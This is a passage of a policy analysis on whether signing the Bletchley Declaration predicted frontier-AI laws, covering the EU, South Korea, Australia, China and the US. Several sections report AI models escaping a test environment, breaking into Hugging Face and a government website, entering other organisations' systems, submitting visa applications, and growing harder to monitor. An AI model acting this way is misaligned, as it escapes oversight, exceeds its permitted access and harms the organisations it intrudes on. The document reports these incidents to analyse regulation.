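The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models in Europe, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. He says the requests are based on the assumption that providers have used that time to prepare. Providers whose models pose systemic risk had to answer extra questions.

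Incidents that summer posed a harder test. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. By October the AI Office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) noted that the Act may not cover a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Lawyers disagree about how far the Act's duties reach, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

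The gap matters a good deal for catastrophic risk because a model can escape human control before anyone sells it. Taking a dangerous model off the European market would protect European customers, but it would not obviously stop a Californian company from training the model or using it internally.

In November the Commission asked the two companies for more detail on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaigners and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. So the EU has the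 strongest powers of any signatory except China but has barely begun to use them.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU weakened parts of the AI Act through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025. Digital Policy Alert, a database of legislation, records a provisional deal on 7 May, votes in June and entry into force on 27 July, six days before the rules on high-risk systems would have started to apply.

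The amendments mainly gave companies more time to comply with those rules. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the rules for stand-alone systems in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices and aviation equipment from 2 August 2028. The EU also gave providers of existing systems that generate synthetic media until December 2026 to add watermarks, and it softened the duty on companies to train their staff.

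Lawmakers had practical reasons for the delay. According to CMS, an international law firm, technical standards and guidance were late, and member states were slow to set up national authorities. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement.

The duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk, kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. The AI Office also gained sole responsibility for supervising AI systems built by the same company, or group of companies, as the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. Previously, national authorities would have supervised many of these systems.

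The Omnibus therefore loosened the EU's rules on uses of AI, but not its law on frontier models. Under pressure to help business, the EU postponed protections for job applicants and pupils but kept the duties aimed at catastrophic harm, so the delay to the AI Act was not a retreat from Bletchley. The EU may have made this choice partly because the frontier duties fall on a handful of companies, most of them American, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of European ones.

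### South Korea's high threshold

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Yoo (2026) describes the country as the second jurisdiction, after the EU, to adopt a comprehensive AI regime. Most of the act covers support for industry, labels for AI-generated content, and "high-impact" uses.

Article 32 is the part that counts as frontier law. It obliges companies to find, assess and reduce risks while they develop and operate a system, to set up a way of monitoring and responding to incidents, and to submit the results to the science minister. A government decree applies the article only to systems that meet all of these conditions:

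1. The total computation used in training is at least 10^26 operations.
2. The system uses the most advanced AI technology.
3. It could have broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or basic rights.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have frontier duties in the EU but not in South Korea. Developers also keep getting more capability from the same amount of computation, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models each year unless the government lowers it.

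Enforcement is weak for now. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, the science ministry will generally hold off on fines and investigations for at least a year unless there is serious harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. The ministry speaks of "minimum regulation". Before the act took effect, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published an analysis quoting ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". IAPP also notes that the government renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee.

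Even after the grace period, the maximum fine under the Korean law will be 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, the EU's maximum is $300 million. The Korean law is binding, but it costs companies so little that it is weak evidence of the government's concern about AI risk.

South Korea's AI Basic Act could still become stricter. Members of parliament introduced nine amendments between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would let the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. Its sponsors argue that the act has no proper safety regime for dangerous models, which is fair, given its high threshold. Other amendments would loosen the rules on labelling AI-generated content. In November the National AI Strategy Committee decided that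 the government should revise existing laws before writing new ones, but that defence and security should have a separate law (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

Of the signatories' frontier laws, South Korea's is the most likely to owe something to the summits, because the country hosted one. But its legislators had been introducing AI bills since 2020. South Korea's compute threshold matches the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, while the Bletchley and Seoul texts contain no numerical threshold. Parliament had already impeached President Yoon, who hosted the summit and signed for South Korea, when it passed the act with support from both main parties, so the act did not depend on him.

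### Japan and Canada: no duties on frontier developers

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 whose main purpose is to promote research and use. It created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, required a national plan, and made companies responsible for cooperating with government policy. Officials can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and offer guidance, but the law has no fines, no compute threshold and no category for frontier models.

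Japan signed every text at Bletchley and Seoul, and few governments had endorsed more. It evidently took the subject seriously, but it still chose public expertise and voluntary arrangements, the first two steps of the scale. Its earlier AI policy had relied on voluntary guidelines for years, so anyone familiar with that policy could have predicted the choice without looking at Japan's signatures.

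Canada came closer to a frontier law. In June 2022 the government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which originally covered "high-impact" systems, as part of a larger privacy bill. In October 2023 the minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, outlined amendments that would add duties for general-purpose systems, and he sent the text to a parliamentary committee at the end of November. The Bletchley summit took place between those dates, so it can't have been the source of the idea. The whole bill lapsed in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament suspended. His party won the next election but did not bring the act back.

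The government introduced different measures in June 2026. *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026) lists an AI strategy, a ban on social media for children under 16 and a privacy bill. An online safety bill, C-34, reached the House of Commons on 10 June (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*). It would require companies behind chatbots to act "responsibly", reduce harmful content and have protocols for users at risk of suicide, self-harm or violence (paNOW, 2026, *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'*).

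In September, AI minister Evan Solomon confirmed that Canada would have a powerful technology regulator (Nichols, 2026, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*). The government has thus become more willing to regulate AI companies, but for harms to users rather than catastrophic risk. The regulator could later take on duties covering frontier models if Parliament passed them.

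### Australia's three changes of course

Australia's government proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" in September 2024, ten months after signing at Bletchley. They would have applied to high-risk uses of AI and to the most capable general-purpose models. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended against them because it thought existing laws could serve the same purpose without discouraging innovation. The government dropped the guardrails that December. Its national plan relied on existing regulators and a new safety institute that would give them independent advice, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*.

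The same party and the same prime minister, Anthony Albanese, governed throughout, so this reversal counts against a commitment effect.

Ministers reversed themselves again on 15 July 2026, when Albanese announced mandatory national AI standards and an Office of AI in his own department. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026) calls this a significant shift away from voluntary instruments. The announcement mostly concerned data centres and copyright. For instance, data centre operators would have to pay for their own grid connections and produce more energy than they used.

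Duties for frontier developers followed on 10 November, after an incident involving an Australian government website. In June, a prototype OpenAI model looking for health statistics had got around the site's restrictions and reached private files. OpenAI did not tell the government until September, when it wrote to a general inbox that staff checked once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026). Ministers ordered a review and accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One was to consider requiring companies to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, and another concerned criminal penalties for the most serious breaches, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026).

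The planned law would require companies to secure their models throughout development and use, let outsiders evaluate them, publish safety frameworks and report incidents quickly. A new regulator could impose "significant" penalties. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* presents the plan as a response to the June breach. The July speech shows that the government was already moving towards mandatory rules of some kind, so the breach may have had more effect on what the new duties cover than on the decision to regulate.

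The government has not set a date for introducing the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Ministers have already dropped one set of duties, and forecasters should allow for them doing so again. An observer would have coded Australia as "proposed" at the end of 2024 and "dropped" at the end of 2025, although its signature has not changed since 2024.

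### China: binding rules on content, guidance on catastrophe

China signed the Bletchley Declaration but declined to sign the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Its rules are more extensive than those of most signatories, but the binding ones mainly cover dangers other than catastrophic AI risk. The table draws on *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

| Measure | Date | Binding on developers? | Catastrophic risk |
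|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Yes | Not a focus |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024, updated 2025 | No | Weapons of mass destruction and loss of control |
| National Emergency Response Plan | February 2025 | No, it directs public authorities | Lists AI security incidents beside earthquakes and epidemics |
| Basic security standard for generative AI | April 2025 | Recommended | Not a focus; covers 31 other kinds of risk |
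| Emergency response guidelines | September 2025 | No | Partly, including AI-generated cyberattacks |
| Revised Cybersecurity Law | October 2025 | Yes | General language on monitoring and assessing AI risks |

The Interim Measures let regulators keep some models off the market, a power that few other governments have. A company whose model could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register it and pass a security assessment before offering it to the public. In form, this is step 4 of the scale, but the assessment concerns socialist values, discrimination, fair commercial conduct, individual rights and reliability. Regulators might therefore approve a model that could help someone make a pathogen and reject a harmless one that discussed politics too freely.

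The recommended standard is not entirely optional, because it sets out specific criteria for the assessment that the binding measures require. If regulators added tests for dangerous abilities to that standard, China could have something close to a frontier law without passing a new law. The paper similarly recommends that regulators require evaluations of catastrophic risk and make developers maintain safety frameworks like those in the EU's code of practice.

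In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, voluntarily went further by promising, through a state-supported industry alliance, to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" that trigger more safeguards and "red lines" that may stop development or release. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, but no law requires anyone to adopt it.

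China's refusal to sign the Seoul statement poorly predicted its later interests. Four months afterwards, its technical committee on cybersecurity standards published the governance framework, which names the same two dangers as the statement. The 2025 update added the prevention of loss of control as a principle. Several governments that did sign in Seoul have published nothing comparable. The Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, before the Bletchley summit, so Bletchley cannot have caused them.

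### India, Brazil and the remaining signatories

India's November 2025 guidelines advise companies on safe and accountable AI and rely on existing law to deal with abuses. The government decided it did not need a separate AI statute for now. India's hosting of the 2026 summit did not lead to a law on frontier models.

Brazil is the only signatory in Latin America, Africa or the Gulf with a serious proposal. The bill its Senate passed in December 2024 mostly covers rights and risky uses, but it also includes duties for general-purpose systems that could pose systemic risk. Its sponsor introduced it in May 2023, six months before the Bletchley summit. Chile's bill grades uses of AI much as the EU's rules on high-risk systems do, so passing it would not give Chile a law on frontier models.

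Most of the other governments have strategies or ethical principles. In Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, these deal largely with skills, infrastructure and economic growth. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are spending heavily to attract data centres, so they have a reason to avoid rules that might deter companies. The lack of a frontier law is more notable in the Emirates because it has developers of its own to regulate, including the institute that makes the Falcon models.

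For a country without frontier AI companies, the lack of a law is only weak evidence of indifference to catastrophic risk. Nigeria could require OpenAI to submit its models for testing, but it would struggle to check the results, and the company might withdraw its service. Australia and the EU can ask for more because their markets are richer and they have more experts to hire.

### AI laws in countries that did not sign

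Several countries that did not sign the declaration have passed national AI laws. Kazakhstan's took effect in January 2026 and Vietnam's in March. Both borrow from the European approach of grading systems by risk. Kazakhstan bans some uses, such as manipulating people, and requires labels on AI-generated content. Vietnam sorts systems into three levels by the harm they could cause in use, and providers of systems in the highest level must meet the most requirements before putting them into service. Taiwan, which is not a UN member, passed a basic act in December 2025 that mostly sets principles and directs ministries to review their own rules.

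These laws do not appear to cover frontier risk. None seems to set a compute threshold for the most capable models, or to require developers to test whether a model could help with weapons or evade human control. In Vietnam, a sufficiently dangerous model might be classed as high-risk because of how someone uses it, but that is different from a duty on the company that trained it. Kazakhstan and Vietnam seem to have borrowed from the EU's rules on uses but not from its chapter on systemic risk.

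Kazakhstan and Vietnam, neither of which signed the declaration, passed AI laws before Britain, Canada or India did. Counting any AI law as follow-through would therefore put these two countries ahead of many signatories. Counting only laws on frontier models excludes them both and makes signing look slightly more predictive of domestic policy, though South Korea is the only signatory outside the EU with such a law.

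Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which did not attend the Bletchley summit, will probably be the next non-signatories with a law on frontier models. They are expected to adopt the AI Act through the European Economic Area, which extends much of the EU's market law to them.

### Better predictors than a signature

EU membership predicted which countries would have a binding law on frontier models better than signing the Bletchley Declaration did. Of the 28 countries that signed in November 2023, only seven had such a law within three years, namely South Korea and six EU members. The other 21 EU members also had one, though they hadn't signed. No country outside the EU except South Korea had one.

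Comparing EU membership with signing as a predictor is a little unfair, since those countries have the law because they are EU members. In November 2023 it was also uncertain whether the Act would include strong duties on models, as the paper from France, Germany and Italy shows. But the negotiations were public, so anyone following them could have made a useful estimate of the probability, and the list of signatories would not have improved it.

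Hosting leading developers also seems to make a frontier law harder to pass, although it gives a government more to regulate. Neither the United States nor China, where nearly all of these developers are based, has a national frontier law. The EU and Australia mainly regulate, or plan to regulate, other countries' companies. South Korea has ambitious developers and set a threshold high enough to exempt most of them. France and Germany became less keen on binding rules once they had companies to protect. California is an important exception, because it is home to most of the leading American laboratories and still passed a frontier law.

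Until 2026, governments' earlier habits of regulation predicted their AI policy well. The EU had already written strict laws on data protection and product safety, and it treated AI similarly. Japan and Singapore had preferred voluntary guidance and kept to it. Australia had also preferred voluntary guidance, starting with its AI ethics principles of 2019, so a forecaster would have expected no binding duties on frontier models there. That prediction proved wrong because an AI agent broke into a government website, and perhaps also because public opinion had changed more widely. Such incidents are hard to forecast, but once one has happened, it is probably better evidence about the next law than anything a government signed beforehand.

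Counting the EU once is fairer, because its 27 countries made one decision, and it somewhat strengthens the case that signing predicts legislation. On that count, two of the 23 signatories have a frontier law, and none of the 144 non-signatories does. If two laws were distributed at random among these 167 governments, both would go to signatories only about once in 55 tries. Signing and legislating therefore go together to some extent. But Britain did not choose whom to invite at random, and most of the 144 non-signatories are small or poor and have little AI industry. A proper comparison would need uninvited countries that resemble South Korea, and there are very few.

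The result could also change quickly because there are only two positive cases. South Korea is the only signatory outside the EU with a frontier law, and Australia will become the second if its parliament passes the planned law in 2027. If Australia does not pass it and South Korea extends its grace period, a strict coder might count none.

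## The United States: two reversals after one signature

The United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023 and has not withdrawn its endorsement, but federal policy on frontier AI has since changed direction twice. President Donald Trump ended the main federal duties on frontier developers in January 2025, and in June 2026 his administration began to restrict new models more forcefully than his predecessor had. Because the endorsement stayed the same throughout, it can't explain either change, though an observer who used it to predict policy would still have been right some of the time.

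### The reporting duties of October 2023

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023). Its reporting duties relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950 that lets the president demand information from companies for national defence. They applied to companies developing models with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Such a company had to tell the government:

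- what training it was doing or planning, and how it protected that work from theft and sabotage
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it secured them
- how the model had performed in tests where people tried to make it do dangerous things

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report where they were and how powerful they were.

This was a weak form of step 3 on the follow-through scale. The duties were binding, but companies did not have to reduce the dangers they reported, and no official gained the power to stop a model. The Commerce Department began collecting reports in early 2024. That September it proposed a rule to require them quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Biden left office.

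The executive order came before the signature, so the signature did not cause it. In July 2023, when the White House announced voluntary safety promises from seven AI companies, it said it was working on an executive order. The approaching summit may have affected the date of the order, but the United States fits the selection effect well because its government was already acting on frontier risk when it signed.

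### The deregulatory turn of 2025

Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal Biden's order, and he did so on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The federal reporting requirement for frontier models had lasted less than fifteen months. On 23 January he signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which required officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to write a new action plan within 180 days.

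In February, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States then declined to sign the summit's statement. Like the Bletchley signature, Vance's speech required no action from the government, but it was more informative because most governments at a summit would rather please their hosts. It also matched what the administration had already done.

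The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. Most of it concerned removing regulation, building data centres and selling American AI abroad. But it also gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed safety institute, the task of evaluating frontier models for risks involving cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and it supported research into understanding and controlling AI systems. So the administration removed the binding duties of step 3 while keeping much of steps 1 and 2.

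It also tried to stop the states from regulating AI themselves. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December, Trump signed an executive order (Federal Register, 2025) giving the attorney general 30 days to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also set the goal of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. The state laws remained, since a president can't repeal a state's statute by executive order.

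### June 2026: the government restricts two models

The second reversal began with a new capability. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to hack. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set out this procedure:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", using classified tests of its hacking ability.
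2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together select the partners who get early access.

Developers take part voluntarily, and Section 3(c) bars reading the order as authorizing "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen. The order mentions neither Bletchley nor Seoul. Even so, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers a government benchmark of this kind a sturdier basis for reviewing models than anything in Biden's order (*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*).

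Ten days later, on 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, according to *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026). Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. Officials had reportedly found ways to get around their safeguards, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026).

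Anthropic complied but said the government's reasoning was wrong. According to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*, it disabled both models for all its customers. It presumably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign, so Americans lost access too, even though the order was about foreigners. By 1 July the Commerce Department had agreed to lift the controls, and Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, expected Anthropic to switch the models back on.

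The federal government forced a company to withdraw a model for nearly three weeks, as step 4 of the scale describes. It was willing to stop a model, but it used a power over exports to do so. The country still has no frontier law, so no federal statute sets out when a model is too dangerous to release, what evidence the government needs, or what a developer must do to get the model back on the market.

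### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In mid-September Trump was still calling the danger from AI a "hoax" and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). On 29 September, he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

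In the two-page accord, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of control over frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and models that break into systems without permission.
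2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump also signed an executive order unrelated to these controls the same day. It replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026).

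On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force (CBS News), chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its 15 October meeting, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Members also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three kinds of risk (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). One of these risks, "model control and accountability", is close to loss of control, which the administration left out of CAISI's priorities in June 2025.

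The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, and one of them, the defence official Emil Michael, is building a system for developers to report breaches and hacks. But the October meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

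The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published deadlines that the six companies had agreed with the task force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary and there is no date for finishing an audit (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), so a company could meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract on 31 December.

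Still, an outsider can check whether a company has hired an auditor, so the accord is easier to test than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The table separates the federal measures that had legal force from those that did not.

| Federal measure | Period | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties in Biden's order | October 2023 to January 2025 | Binding until Trump revoked them |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Binding on Anthropic while they lasted |
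| Government access to models before release | Framework completed in August 2026 | Voluntary under the June order |
| Controls and audits in the accord | Since September 2026 | Voluntary |
| Deadlines for hiring auditors and setting standards | December 2026 and January 2027 | Voluntary |

### Whether a release needs government approval

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, an issue of the newsletter Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in passing that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. They offer no evidence for this there. Most of the evidence comes from the summer.

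On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked for the limited release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the request "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic.

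The Center is close to the Democratic Party and has reasons to distrust Trump, but some on the right agree with it. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, described the June order as a de facto preapproval regime. CNBC then reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the government had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models early.

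A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases. That appears to be correct as a statement of law. Writers for Just Security, a law and policy site, argue that the administration could not impose licensing without a statute and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

These accounts are compatible. A developer needs no licence, but one that ignores a request knows that the Commerce Department can cut off its foreign customers within days of a launch. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could not in practice keep their most capable models on general release without the government's assent. It is less clear whether this applies to every developer or has become routine. The government finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by 13 October, when Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which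 models it covers. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two assessments are not independent.

The White House has also tried to control which other governments see American models. In September it asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American officials review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A government this cautious about a close ally's testers would probably find it hard to accept a rival's inspectors, which any treaty with serious verification would require.

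### Frontier laws in the states

The lasting duties on American developers come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI bill by State Senator Scott Wiener and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener then expanded a smaller bill, SB 53, to fit their recommendations, as he explained in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed SB 53, which is less strict than the vetoed bill, in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's revoked order, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law defines a catastrophic risk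 as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and its requirements take effect in January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days unless the incident poses an imminent danger to life.

These laws are stricter than Biden's order in that they require companies to follow their own safety frameworks, but they do not let a state stop a model. Both governors signed after Trump had revoked the federal duties, and California's lawmakers acted partly because the federal government had not. States that had not signed the Bletchley declaration were thus legislating on the risk it describes, while the federal government, which had signed it, was dismantling its own rules and trying to override theirs.

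### Three bills in Congress

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but the proposals before it became much stronger during 2026. In June, House members released a draft that would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year and frozen state laws on AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, three senators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to challenge in court, but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

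By early December, three bills in circulation included a power to block models and would leave stronger state laws in force. They are the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House; the MONITOR Act, from the Democratic senator Adam Schiff; and a revised FRONTIER Act, from the Democratic representative Lori Trahan. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The table follows Hashim and colleagues, who give a timetable only for the SAFE AI Act.

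| Bill | Who tests models | Who may block a model | When duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The commerce secretary | Emergency powers almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The regulator, whose approval a developer needs before any release | No date reported |
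| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, through the new regulator | No date reported |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, so the act would cover the period before release that the EU's AI Act may leave out. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

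The 18-month delay is a serious weakness. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and the government was restricting its successor by June, so most of the act's duties would take effect several model generations too late. The commerce secretary's emergency powers would cover some of that period, but only after someone had noticed a danger.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any that have not passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help because the bills mostly have Democratic sponsors, but Trump could veto them. Industry has its own proposals. A draft bill by Anthropic leaked in October, and *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says it would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today.

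### Why policy changed twice

The election of a new president is enough to explain the first reversal. Trump had promised to revoke the order and did so within hours of taking office, with no new information about the risks to prompt it. The same president was in office in 2026, so the second reversal needs another explanation.

National security best explains what happened in June. The executive order calls for measuring hacking ability and gives the decision to the head of the NSA, and the directive to Anthropic was aimed at foreigners. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, sees the order as an attempt to reconcile opposition to regulation with the recognition that the government could not ignore serious security risks. The administration does not seem to see a reversal. In the June order, it still praises itself for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" on AI developers,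 and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to advance innovation as well as cybersecurity.

Competition with China is part of national security, but it can be a reason either to restrict AI or to avoid restricting it. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, cited this competition as the reason not to slow AI development. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on American models could hand Chinese companies a victory. Fear of China can explain why the government wanted to keep dangerous models from foreigners, but it doesn't predict tighter AI policy in general.

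Break-ins by AI agents into other organisations' systems explain the autumn measures better than the spring ones. The order and the directive both came before OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The accord specifically covers models that hack into systems in unintended ways, and the task force asks companies to report such cases. The incidents very likely influenced that wording.

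Public opinion probably mattered too, though its effect is harder to isolate. The accord came five weeks before the midterm elections, and a Transformer poll later found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. Politicians who expect to face those voters in 2028 have a reason to sponsor strong bills now. But voters' fears are a poor explanation for the summer's measures, because a government trying mainly to reassure the public is unlikely to have kept its testing framework secret.

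There is little sign that the Bletchley signature influenced US policy. The June order gives only security and innovation as its reasons. Biden's administration had chosen its policy before it signed, which counts against reading the 2025 reversal as a sign that the signature bound only that administration.

### What the signature would have predicted

Suppose one observer predicted that a government that signed at Bletchley would do more about frontier risk in the next period than it was doing at the time. Another ignored the signature and predicted that policy would follow what the president had said about regulating AI. The table compares their predictions over three periods.

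| Period | Federal action on frontier risk | Forecast from the signature | Forecast from the president's stated views |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to January 2025 | Increased: reports from developers, a safety institute, testing agreements | Right | Right |
| January to December 2025 | Decreased: reporting duties revoked, state laws under attack, some testing kept | Wrong | Right |
| January to December 2026 | Increased: models restricted, early access for the government, the accord | Right | Wrong |

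Each observer was right two times out of three. Three periods are far too few to rank the rules, and dividing the periods differently would change the scores. For instance, if the last period had ended in May 2026, the forecast based on the signature would have been wrong twice.

The signature's success as a predictor in 2026 was also largely luck. A forecast based only on the signature never changes, so it comes true whenever policy tightens for any reason. In January 2026 the signature gave no grounds to expect a model that could hack well enough to alarm the NSA, and an observer who had seen that forecast fail for the past year would have had good reason to stop using it. News of Mythos in April was a much better warning of what the government would do in June.

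The rule does worse on harder questions. An observer who expected the federal government, having signed, to pass a frontier AI law would have been wrong in all three periods, and one who expected it to leave stronger state laws alone would have been wrong from 2025 onwards. Nobody could have predicted from the declaration that the president who revoked Biden's reporting duties would issue the first American order to withdraw a frontier model.

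## The United Kingdom: the summit's host without a frontier law

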